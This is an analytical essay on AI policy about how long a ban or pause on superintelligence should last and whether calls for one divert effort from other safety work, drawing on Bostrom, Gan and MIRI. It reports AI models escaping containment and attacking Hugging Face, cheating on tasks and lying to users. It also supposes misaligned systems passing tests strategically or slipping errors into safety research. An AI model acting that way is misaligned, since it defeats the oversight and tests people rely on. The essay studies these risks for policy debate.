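|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 10% | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 85% |
| 200% | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 94% |

If the risk fell by 1% of its value each year, waiting another year would cut a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people would die in the meantime. After ten years, a person's chance of living to see a success would have dropped from 50% to 43%. Very fast progress also favors a short wait, because hardly any risk is left after a few years. The best wait is longest at rates in between, but with a 50% starting risk it never exceeds nine and a half years.

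A higher starting risk can justify a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 99%, waiting 33 years is worthwhile even if the risk falls by only 1% a year, because an immediate launch would almost certainly kill everyone. But waiting too long can cancel the benefit. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching after 26 years is no better than launching today, since nearly half of the people now alive would have died by then.

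All this counts only people alive today. For someone who counts future generations equally, ordinary deaths are not a reason to hurry, and the danger of waiting is that some other disaster destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 39 years.

Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that no one has measured *k*, which is how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan's scenario assumes that a month at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict risk rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan represents those rules as a year-long pause.

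The scenario is more useful for comparing ways to use a pause. If a laboratory gives all its computing power to customers, it still learns about safety by watching its models in use, but at half the usual speed. If it instead moves the computing power it uses to build stronger models into safety research, it learns roughly 2.2 times as fast as usual. Over 12 months, the customers-only pause removes about 40% of the later danger, and the safety pause removes about 89%.

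### Bostrom's timing models

Bostrom worked through the same trade-off in more detail, counting the years people live before the launch. With a starting risk of 50%, he finds that the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year and 3.9 years if it halves each year. If it falls by a hundredth each year, it is best to launch at once.

Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best wait, because the extra centuries count for less while dying soon still counts almost in full. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3, and at 1% progress it rises from zero to 29 years. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, people would be impatient to reach it, and the waits fall to 6.7 years and zero. Bostrom also includes the reluctance to risk one's life that health economists have measured, which raises the waits to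 8.4 and 4.4 years. Even after 8.4 years, the launch would have a 21% chance of killing everyone.

These versions assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system, test it in confinement and use it to help with their work. In one scenario the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which brings it down to about 26%. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead of 5% during the five-year period, the best pause is 4.1 years. In most of his scenarios the best pause is months to a few years, though it can be six years when the starting risk is 80% or more.

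When Bostrom also lets the decision maker choose how soon AGI arrives, it is often best to speed up. If AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50% and safety is improving by 5% a year, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years sooner than without intervention. This is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

One company might manage a pause of that length alone. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a leader six months ahead can halt for about 12 months before its follower catches up, because the follower learns mostly by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

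Better medicine would reduce the harm of waiting. If deaths before the launch fell to the very low rate that Bostrom expects after it, the best pause in the 50% example would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate. A commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post complained that he never estimates how likely such medicine is without superintelligence. The complaint is fair, since the estimate could change his advice. Bostrom replied to a similar point that progress against aging has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts that possibility as another reason to pause as late as possible.

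With safety tests, the launch date can depend on the results instead of being fixed in advance. In Bostrom's version, the system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. A system with an 80% risk fails four tests in five, so one passed test lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%. Testing can make the average launch earlier or later. In one scenario it delays the launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and cuts the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly.

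Much of this assumes that people can keep a finished AGI confined while they study it, and that dangerous systems will fail tests. Neither assumption is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, and they were well short of AGI. A misaligned system that understood it was being tested would have a reason to pass, so a string of passes could be misleading.

### Why MIRI wants decades

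Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty at MIRI, concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. But they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to give an AI the aims its makers intended. They note that developers have not solved much easier problems. People can still trick leading models into producing forbidden output, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. The drafters expect the harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. They also think governments would need at least some years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if someone solved alignment quickly.

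Their proposal conflicts with Bostrom's models less than it seems to. If the risk is 99% today and falls by 1% a year, even Bostrom's simplest timing model gives a wait of 35 years, or 97 years with a 3% discount rate. Someone who believes, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that any launch with current methods would kill everyone can accept Bostrom's method and still want to wait decades.

The two sides also disagree about what researchers can learn before a launch. Suppose safety depends on a single discovery, which has a 10% chance of being made each year, and a launch without it has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If people could recognize the discovery, they could wait for it, and an average person would have an 80% chance of living to see a successful launch. If they could not, they would do best to launch after nine years without knowing whether it had been made, which lowers that chance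 to 64%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could not recognize it, because nobody can test an alignment method on a real superintelligence and survive if it fails.

A treaty built for a long halt can end early if the work goes well, but a launch cannot be undone. This is a good reason to build enforcement that could last for decades. It is a weaker reason to promise that the halt will last that long, because people would die while waiting, and the body in charge might keep finding reasons to extend it.

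Scher and colleagues argue against Bostrom's recommendation to pause late, because developers could train a dangerous system before anyone realized it. But stopping early keeps safety researchers from studying the system that matters. If rapid progress in safety comes only once they can study it, some of the decades before then would achieve little.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

A short pause might be enough if AI could do the safety work. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. OpenAI also wants automated safety researchers. Suppose people alone could cut the risk by 3% a year, and people with AI assistants could cut it by 20%. Starting from a 50% risk, AI assistance would then raise the chance of living to see a success from about 50% to 74%, with a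 wait of seven and a half years.

Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They doubt that the first AGIs could solve alignment quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them means taking the risk that the research was supposed to reduce. People would also need to be confident either that the AGIs were aligned or that they could get honest work out of misaligned ones, and Scher and colleagues think both unlikely. Companies have not published detailed versions of the plan.

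In the example above, the gain disappears if the assistants have about a 32% chance of causing a catastrophe. Most of the companies' staff would put that chance far lower for present models, and MIRI would put it higher for systems able to do the whole job.

It also matters whether people can check the work. When OpenAI's agents tried to break out of their containment in September 2026, they found flaws that engineers could confirm and repair. An argument that a future superintelligence will keep the right aims is much harder to check, and a misaligned assistant could slip in an error that nobody notices. So it makes sense to use existing models heavily to find weaknesses, but to be more cautious about relying on them to certify their successors. MIRI's treaty would allow this, since people could keep running existing models, but its research restrictions could still slow safety work that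 overlaps with the banned research.

### Overhang and other ways a delay can backfire

During a halt, an overhang can build up in both chips and methods. If factories keep making chips while nobody may train large models, the first developers to resume can use far more computing power than before. If researchers keep finding better methods, each chip also does more. The world then has less time to notice problems than if training had never stopped.

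In Gan's scenario, a pause greatly speeds up the progress that follows it. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts at virtually everything. If computing power doubles every six months and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, the same progress takes about 11 months after a one-year pause and about one month after a five-year pause. The five-year figure depends on chip stocks growing a thousandfold during the pause, which a sensible treaty would not allow.

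Daniel Kokotajlo raised the overhang objection in an older forum debate, *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*. He has since co-written *AI 2040*, which recommends a long delay. His opponent in the debate answered that overhang matters less if AI capabilities are already set to rise very fast.

Governments can reduce the problem by limiting what builds up, as MIRI's draft would by restricting research and allowing a cap on chip production, or by limiting how fast developers use the stock afterward. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that restarts a year late can keep to the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give the rest to safety research. Gan calls this learning first and then replaying development. If the laboratory spends the whole year on safety research and then replays development with all its spare computing power going to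 safety, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. This holds even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as Gan assumes. Overhang is therefore most dangerous when a ban collapses and everyone rushes to use the stock at once.

Bostrom lists several other ways a pause can backfire:

- A pause that comes too early looks pointless, and people are less willing to accept another when they need it.
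- An exemption for national security moves the work into military projects, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work.
- People get no practice in living with weaker AI before stronger AI arrives.
- The world stays exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.

A ban that stops only careful developers can be worse than no ban. If a cautious company would have launched with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a less scrupulous one instead launches ten years later with a 50% risk, the ban has more than doubled the risk. Whether that happens depends mainly on how many countries join and how well inspectors monitor the rest.

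### Ways to end a ban

The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the ban depend heavily on alignment researchers' record of success and on agreement among experts. Governments might also require progress on unemployment or the balance of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate. A record of success on weaker systems would be encouraging, but the experts would still have to argue that it would carry over to a stronger system that nobody has built.

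Yudkowsky and Soares would rather wait for people who are better at such arguments. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they describe future researchers so intelligent that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it really would. Their plan is to produce these researchers with biotechnology that is beginning to exist and that they think poses no serious risk to the world. This would not require trusting an AI to help.

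But the plan is slow. If it takes 40 years, about 63% of the people alive today will have died by then. If the smarter researchers could get the risk down to 20%, someone who cares only about people now alive should prefer the plan to launching today when today's risk is above about 71%. A 1% yearly chance of a breach that kills everyone raises that threshold to 80%. The plan therefore suits people as pessimistic as those who proposed it, or people who give much weight to future generations. Biotechnology that also slowed aging would make it more attractive to everyone else.

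A monitored joint project would let governments build superintelligence together and stop if something went wrong. Scher and colleagues include one among their conditions for lifting the ban, and *AI 2040* relies on something similar. In that scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* introduces an interview with Kokotajlo and describes the scenario as a cautious decade of solving alignment and spreading power widely while keeping everything reversible.

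Training resumes under the plan's "Total Research Transparency". Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms, as *A short summary of AI 2040* explains. Each government can then see what the other is doing, and outsiders can look for dangerous methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the aim as letting each country take the time it needs without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

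MIRI's draft would do the opposite and ban publishing such research, because published methods also help secret projects. Publishing is safer while training needs so many chips that inspectors can find them. Once a small group can train a dangerous model, the published methods would show it how. A joint project that shared its methods only with inspectors from both sides would be a reasonable compromise, though outsiders would have less chance to catch mistakes.

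### The fear of a secret project

The longer a pause lasts, the more likely it is that someone builds superintelligence in secret. Gan models two rival powers that have both stopped, with one six months behind the other. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive.

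In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. If both countries also do the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts 25 months at the original monitoring cost. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years.

Gan invented the values that the two governments place on winning and surviving, so the months are only illustrative. A cap on chip production would also keep the treaty enforceable for longer. The example treats it as a decisive loss if the follower passes the level where the leader stopped, although the leader would still finish first after restarting. Even so, it shows why a treaty that governments can enforce on the day they sign it may not be enforceable three years later, and why deterrence gives limited protection.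 The cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unattractive would still miss a cheater 68% of the time, so a government that cheated because it miscalculated or did not care about the odds would probably succeed.

Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the ban. Suppose a joint project would have a 30% chance of catastrophe today and 27% after another year of safety work, while a secret project would have a 90% chance. Waiting a year is then better only if the secret project has less than about a 5% chance of succeeding in that time. If leaders also count the people who would die of other causes during the year, the limit falls to about 2%.

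They would have to act on an estimate of that chance, and fear could make the estimate too high. A false report of a secret data center could end a treaty that everyone was obeying. If each government suspected the other was about to quit, each would have a reason to quit first. Inspections therefore have to catch cheating and also reassure governments when there is none.

### What a temporary ban has to contain

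A ban known to be temporary needs a safety program with its own researchers, budget and computing power from the first day. Without one, people give up medical advances and liberty during the ban and face the same danger when it ends. Governments also need a way to measure whether the program is working, because a program that makes 1% progress a year needs a much longer ban than one that makes 10%.

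The treaty has to limit the chips and methods that build up during the ban, and how fast developers can advance after it. Monitoring has to become stricter as cheating takes less time. If governments cannot manage that, they should plan to end the ban while they can still enforce it.

Governments also need to agree on how a ban will end before they start it. A fixed date could force a launch before anyone is ready, and vague conditions could keep the ban in place forever. Written tests that a system can fail would be better, along with regular reviews at which governments compare how much danger another year would remove with how much harm the delay would do. People whose jobs do not depend on the ban should judge the results.

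Governments also need a plan in case the ban ends badly. If intelligence agencies find a secret project a few months from success and nobody can stop it, leaders will have to rely on whatever safety methods exist by then. They will have better options if a joint project already has staff, chips and rules.

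## Whether calls for a total ban draw effort from achievable safety work

Governments that banned self-improving AI would have to pay for a safety program while the ban lasted. Campaigning for a ban also takes people, money, attention and political goodwill, which critics say could achieve smaller but real reductions in risk through measures such as better safety research or a law on testing.

Suppose a year of safety work by a small team would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and a lasting ban would cut it by 20 points. Spending that year campaigning for the ban would reduce the risk more only if it raised the chance of a ban by more than 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. If the ban would only delay the technology and cut the risk by two points, the campaign would have to raise that chance by more than one in 200. Both thresholds double if the campaign also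 adds 0.01 points of risk by provoking opponents. Nobody knows the true figures, but a low chance of success does not by itself make a campaign a waste of effort.

The charge also assumes that the same people and money would otherwise go to safety work, and that this work would achieve something. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

### Four ways a campaign could do harm

Critics often fail to distinguish four mechanisms that need separate tests. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a push for one, could backfire, and nine of them fit under these four mechanisms.

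| Mechanism | Bostrom's matching risks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological: asking for a ban feels like control, so campaigners stop planning for failure | Badly designed rules add costs and box-ticking but leave the real danger untouched | Do campaigners plan for AI arriving anyway? |
| Political: all-or-nothing demands block partial laws | Supporters of AI push back and companies sideline safety researchers; agitation polarizes the debate and turns some people violent | Do partial laws fail because of the demand for a ban? |
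| Selective: careful builders stop and careless ones go on | Work moves underground or to less scrupulous developers; an exemption moves it to the military; treaty members cheat; talk of AI's strategic importance spurs rival countries | Do careless developers gain ground when careful ones stop? |
| Reputational: failed warnings discredit later ones | Nobody pauses, no catastrophe follows, and people stop believing those who warned; a pause comes too early and looks pointless | Do people discount new warnings after old ones fail? |

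The other five are costs of an actual pause: a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources, longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI, a drift toward totalitarian control, overhang, and a temporary halt that becomes permanent. Although they matter in deciding whether a ban is a good idea, they have little bearing on whether calling for one wastes effort.

Bostrom describes the ways a call for a pause could backfire as "many and quite plausible" but does not estimate how likely any of them is. Some cannot happen together. For example, a call for a pause cannot be ignored and also lead to a permanent ban, so the length of the list is a poor measure of the total danger.

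### The wish to feel in control

Yudkowsky offered a psychological explanation in 2001, when he still opposed a ban. He wrote that people who learn of a threat run the other way, even if running kills them and a ten-degree change of course would be safer. They stay tense until they feel in control, and any intervention relieves the tension, even one that makes matters worse. They also flinch from unpleasant possibilities, so they cannot accept any chance of failure or plan for it. He concluded that campaigners for relinquishment were unlikely to prepare for AI arriving despite their efforts, or to notice if they were slowing safe AI more than dangerous AI.

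Yudkowsky's own later campaign is a counterexample, since he and Soares say outright that a ban cannot last forever. MIRI's treaty proposal also discusses what leaders should do if the ban starts to fail. The Sanders and Casar bill fits his description better because it proposes a permanent ban with no exit, although the department it would create would also write safety rules for other advanced AI.

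Safety work can give the same false comfort. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, recalls telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He says he needed to believe this to keep doing work he loved. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, on colleagues who accept the race as inevitable and concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible.

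Bostrom's worry about box-ticking applies at least as much to moderate rules as to a ban, because an inspector can check whether a data center is idle more easily than whether a company's safety report is honest. And explaining why a policy appeals to people does not show that the policy is wrong.

### What happened to partial laws

A demand for a ban could block partial laws if campaigners opposed them as inadequate, or if legislators came to see every safety proposal as a step toward a ban. A commenter on *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* feared that AI researchers would similarly start seeing safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". The post's author replied that a separate group could call for postponement without involving the safety researchers.

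In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill, short of a ban, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require companies to test their frontier models and have independent evaluators assess them. Companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only over a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws.

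People who wanted strong regulation attacked Anthropic's draft AI bill as too weak. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* found that it would override more state law and provide less enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but also weaker than the FRONTIER Act. From the other side, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, warned that its lower threshold for frontier AI could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) on iXBT. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the override of state laws, reconsider the risk thresholds and propose ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators.

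These critics compared the bill with a stronger partial law, not with a ban, so the episode is poor evidence that demands for a ban block partial laws. It does show that people who agree on the need for regulation can still reject a modest bill. CNA gives political division and heavy lobbying by technology companies as other reasons why Congress had not passed a federal AI law.

Bullock also wrote that political momentum had moved significantly toward safety since the House bill appeared in the summer, so new bills should go further. In those months OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, Coxon resigned, and Sanders and Casar introduced their ban. If the ban had made partial laws harder to pass, their supporters would likely have lowered their aims, but Bullock was raising his. The incidents may explain the shift even if the ban contributed nothing.

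Bullock saw one respectable reason for weaker enforcement, which was that a president could abuse an emergency power to shut down a company he disliked. Anthropic had cause to worry about this because the Trump administration had barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

The dispute also concerned bargaining. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi argues that a company circulating a bill is in effect stating what it wants, so opening with a compromise is a bad sign. Cimino held that some members of Congress will not pass a law that leaves state and federal regulators unconstrained, so any serious draft has to address those members' concerns.

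An ambitious demand can help or hurt the chances of winning more modest regulation, depending on how far it goes. Suppose legislators grant half of what advocates ask for. Asking for ten units of regulation then yields five, and asking for six yields three. But if asking for ten carries a 50% chance that legislators refuse to negotiate, it yields only 2.5 on average, and the smaller request is better. Legislators are much more likely to refuse to negotiate over a demand to ban superintelligence forever than over a demand for stronger evaluators.

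California's experience is consistent with either view. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious safety bill. A year later the state enacted a lighter one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic supported it after reflecting on the failure of SB 1047, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The earlier bill may have made the later one look reasonable, or it may have delayed regulation by a year. Neither bill was a ban, so the case is even weaker evidence about the effect of calling for one.

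Bostrom's warning about extremism has some support. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. The attack is evidence that fear of extinction can lead someone to violence. It did not visibly set back legislation, since the FRONTIER Act came a few months later.

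### When careful developers stop first

Yudkowsky also argued in 2001 that if society treats all AI research as irresponsible or illegal, the most advanced project is far more likely to belong to a fringe group or rogue state that cares less about safety. A ban would hide projects from the public and stop researchers from spreading safe methods. A commenter in the forum debate added that secret projects have no outsiders to point out a fatal flaw, so the least cautious group is likely to move first.

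Scher and colleagues want a global halt for this reason, so the argument counts mainly against a campaign that could win only a partial ban.

By November 2026 this had become a dispute about what worried employees should do. One side favored "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), a strategy in which employees who think their company is being reckless resign at once and explain their concerns to the press and governments. Scott Alexander opposed it. He wanted to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, use the lead to work on safety, and release the system at the last possible moment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan amounts in practice to the cruder nationalist one of racing ahead because "we" are the good guys.

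Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon had described the same reasoning at Anthropic. He said people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that nobody else would act responsibly. If several companies each believe this of the others, each has a reason to speed up.

Whether a resignation helps depends on how much safer the careful company is than its rivals. Suppose it would run a 20% risk of catastrophe, a careless rival would run 50%, and the careful company has a 60% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 32%. If safety-minded employees leave and the company's chance of finishing first falls to 50%, the risk rises to 35%. Their departure could still lower the overall risk if the publicity makes a worldwide slowdown more likely. If a slowdown would halve the risk, its probability would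 have to rise by more than about 17 percentage points. If the careful company's risk is 35% instead of 20%, a rise of about seven points is enough. The example leaves out the danger that the company becomes less careful without them.

Bengio would see almost no difference between the companies, since he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He grants that staying at a company has real advantages, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough.

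The events after Coxon's resignation were encouraging for people who favor speaking out. Within days Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). But slowing down was much harder than agreeing to it in public, because the companies feared antitrust suits if they coordinated and Chinese competitors if they did not, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

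### Warnings that do not come true

If people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, Bostrom expects the public to trust later warnings less. How much trust the warners deserve to lose depends on what they predicted. Suppose an observer thinks the chance of extinction in a given decade is equally likely to be 10% or zero. After a decade without extinction, the observer should still give the 10% figure a 47% chance of being right. If the warners had predicted 95% instead, the observer should go from giving that figure a 50% chance of being right to about 5%.

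The public may not reason this way, and may treat a warning of a 10% risk as a failed prediction as soon as the decade ends. Specific dates make this worse. According to CNA, Amodei said in September 2026 that he feared AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet within six months to a year, so people will be able to judge that fear by the autumn of 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, without giving a date. No passing deadline can disprove their claim, but people who want evidence may also find it less persuasive.

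People who build AI give warnings similar to those of ban campaigners, and they also risk losing credibility. Some commentators suspect the companies of trying to distract attention from present harms. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. The survey supports his point that the warnings are sincere. It also suggests that, at least among researchers, worry about extinction goes together with support for ordinary safety work.

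In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, critics of the argument that AI threatens human extinction call warnings based on it counterproductive to AI safety. They would rather see money go to resilience against disasters that AI could make worse, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. Failed AI warnings could plausibly reduce trust in later ones, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

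### Differential development

The main alternative to a total halt is *differential development*, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology without stopping either outright. Bostrom set out the principle in a 2002 paper on existential risks, arguing that people should delay dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

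Yudkowsky gave similar advice in his 2008 chapter. He suggested that people stop asking whether to develop a technology and instead ask how much they can speed it up or slow it down, then choose within those limits which technologies should come first. Without such choices, technologies often arrive in a bad order. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine.

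Delaying dangerous AI and speeding up work on controlling it can both shorten the time we would have the AI without a reliable way to control it. If dangerous AI is six years away and a reliable control method is ten years away, that gap is four years. Getting the method two years sooner would halve the gap, and so would delaying the AI by two years. People can choose whichever is easier, or do both.

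Speeding up a technology is usually easier than banning it because it needs less agreement. In 2001 Yudkowsky called this approach *selective support*, and noted that supporters of a technology do some good from the start, while supporters of a ban get no benefit until they have enough political power to pass it. In 2008 he wrote that raising a hundred million dollars for research is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

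If control methods are on course to arrive after dangerous AI, extra research can close the gap only if it is small. If dangerous AI is five years away and more funding lets researchers finish a third sooner, methods that would have taken eight years arrive only a few months late. Methods that would have taken 40 years still arrive more than 20 years late. People who think alignment is that hard therefore see little value in achievable safety work without a long halt to AI development. Much of the dispute over whether calls for a ban divert effort comes from this disagreement about how hard alignment is, which counting staff or money cannot settle.

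Protective and dangerous technologies can also be hard to separate. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, then helped turn chatbots into products with hundreds of millions of users. Bengio tries to avoid this problem by working outside the frontier companies. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that answers to no shareholders and aims to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026.

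Achievable safety work may also go undone even when nothing competes with it. The critics at AI as Normal Technology cite pandemic preparation as an example. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, or about $8 billion to $16 billion worldwide. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and governments never carried out most of them, although no campaign for an impossible goal was competing for the money. The critics blame voters, who reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparation before it. If the same is true of AI, the money and attention that a ban campaign uses might not go to safety work even without the campaign.

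### Whether the two efforts share people and money

A forum poster argued that calls for a total ban mostly do not draw effort from achievable safety work, because few people can do useful safety research but many could argue for postponement. In theory the others could earn as much as possible and donate it to researchers, but the poster thought most would not. A commenter replied that people who cannot do technical research may be no better at policy, and that telling governments how powerful AGI could be might make them want it more.

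MIRI is the clearest case of effort moving from research to a ban. In 2001, when it was called the Singularity Institute, it had launched a project to build a friendly AI and was trying to persuade others to adopt its methods. By 2025, a team there was drafting a treaty for a worldwide ban. Its leaders had come to believe that technical work could not succeed in time, so whether the move wasted talent depends on whether they were right.

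The best-known people to leave AI companies in 2026 did not join ban campaigns. Coxon left the AI industry, and Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Benton thinks humanity may not survive the arrival of AI smarter than people, but he is asking for fairly moderate measures. According to Rai (2026), *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, he wants companies to disclose their progress toward recursive self-improvement, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum safety standards and let independent assessors check that they do. Bengio's letter is also an appeal for people to move from one kind of safety work to another. It may draw people away from company safety teams, but most of them would not go to a ban campaign.

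Organized protest was still small in the spring. A March march against the AI race in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. A movement of that size cannot have taken up much of the field's talent. But these examples come from people who attracted press coverage, and nobody has published a count of where staff and donations went.

A campaign for a total ban can easily use up political goodwill that achievable safety work needs, because both depend on the same legislators. A congressional office that spends a month on a ban has a month less to work on a testing law.

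### Whether a radical demand helps moderate ones

Defenders of the campaign reply that a demand for a ban can make smaller demands look reasonable. Sociologists call the influence of radicals on support for moderates a *radical flank effect*, and it can help or hurt the moderates. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside funding for moderate American civil rights groups had grown as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. In two online experiments reported in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a movement's radical faction raised support for its moderate faction by making the moderates look less extreme. Markus Ostarek and colleagues reported in 2024 that after Just Stop Oil climate protesters blocked a motorway around London, people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization.

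These findings don't apply well to a ban on AI. In the 2022 experiments, radical tactics such as destroying property produced the effect, but a radical agenda on its own did not. Most campaigners for a ban have an extreme goal and peaceful methods, so the effect might not appear. Support for a moderate group also doesn't guarantee a law. The history of successful movements is an unreliable guide because, as Yudkowsky noted in 2008, historians write mostly about the few movements that had an impact.

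Bostrom concedes that calls for a pause might do some good even if they fail, since governments could increase funding for AI safety as a more acceptable alternative, or prepare more seriously for AGI. The forum post predicted that the threat of postponement would push companies and universities to spend more on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued the other side, said that evidence of such an effect, such as research on how people respond, could change his mind.

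OpenAI adopted its new safety rules after employees at several laboratories had pressed for a pause, but that pressure may not have been the cause. The company's containment failures in July and September gave it good reason to tighten its rules even if nobody had proposed a ban. Still, the rules show that a company can adopt partial measures while calls for a ban are at their loudest, which counts against the idea that such calls must crowd them out.

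Bostrom thinks a halt achieved by stigmatizing the idea of superintelligence is more likely to become permanent than one that officials adopt for practical reasons. Campaigners who want to be able to lift the halt later therefore have to avoid convincing the public too thoroughly that the technology is evil.

MIRI's plan would waste less effort if its early stages were useful without the later ones. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an end goal, and describe steps governments could take immediately and stages leading up to the full agreement. Finding and registering AI chips, for instance, would help a government enforce export controls or a licensing law even if no halt followed. Bostrom describes another possible middle step, in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle.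 People who oppose a ban could support either measure.

Critics charge that the ban's supporters block partial laws, and the next Congress will test this better than anything that happened in 2026. Casar wants to follow the full ban with a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement, and legislators will probably also consider bills on independent evaluators. The charge will look weak if the ban's supporters vote for those bills, but if they vote them down for falling short of a ban, critics will have their first clear example.
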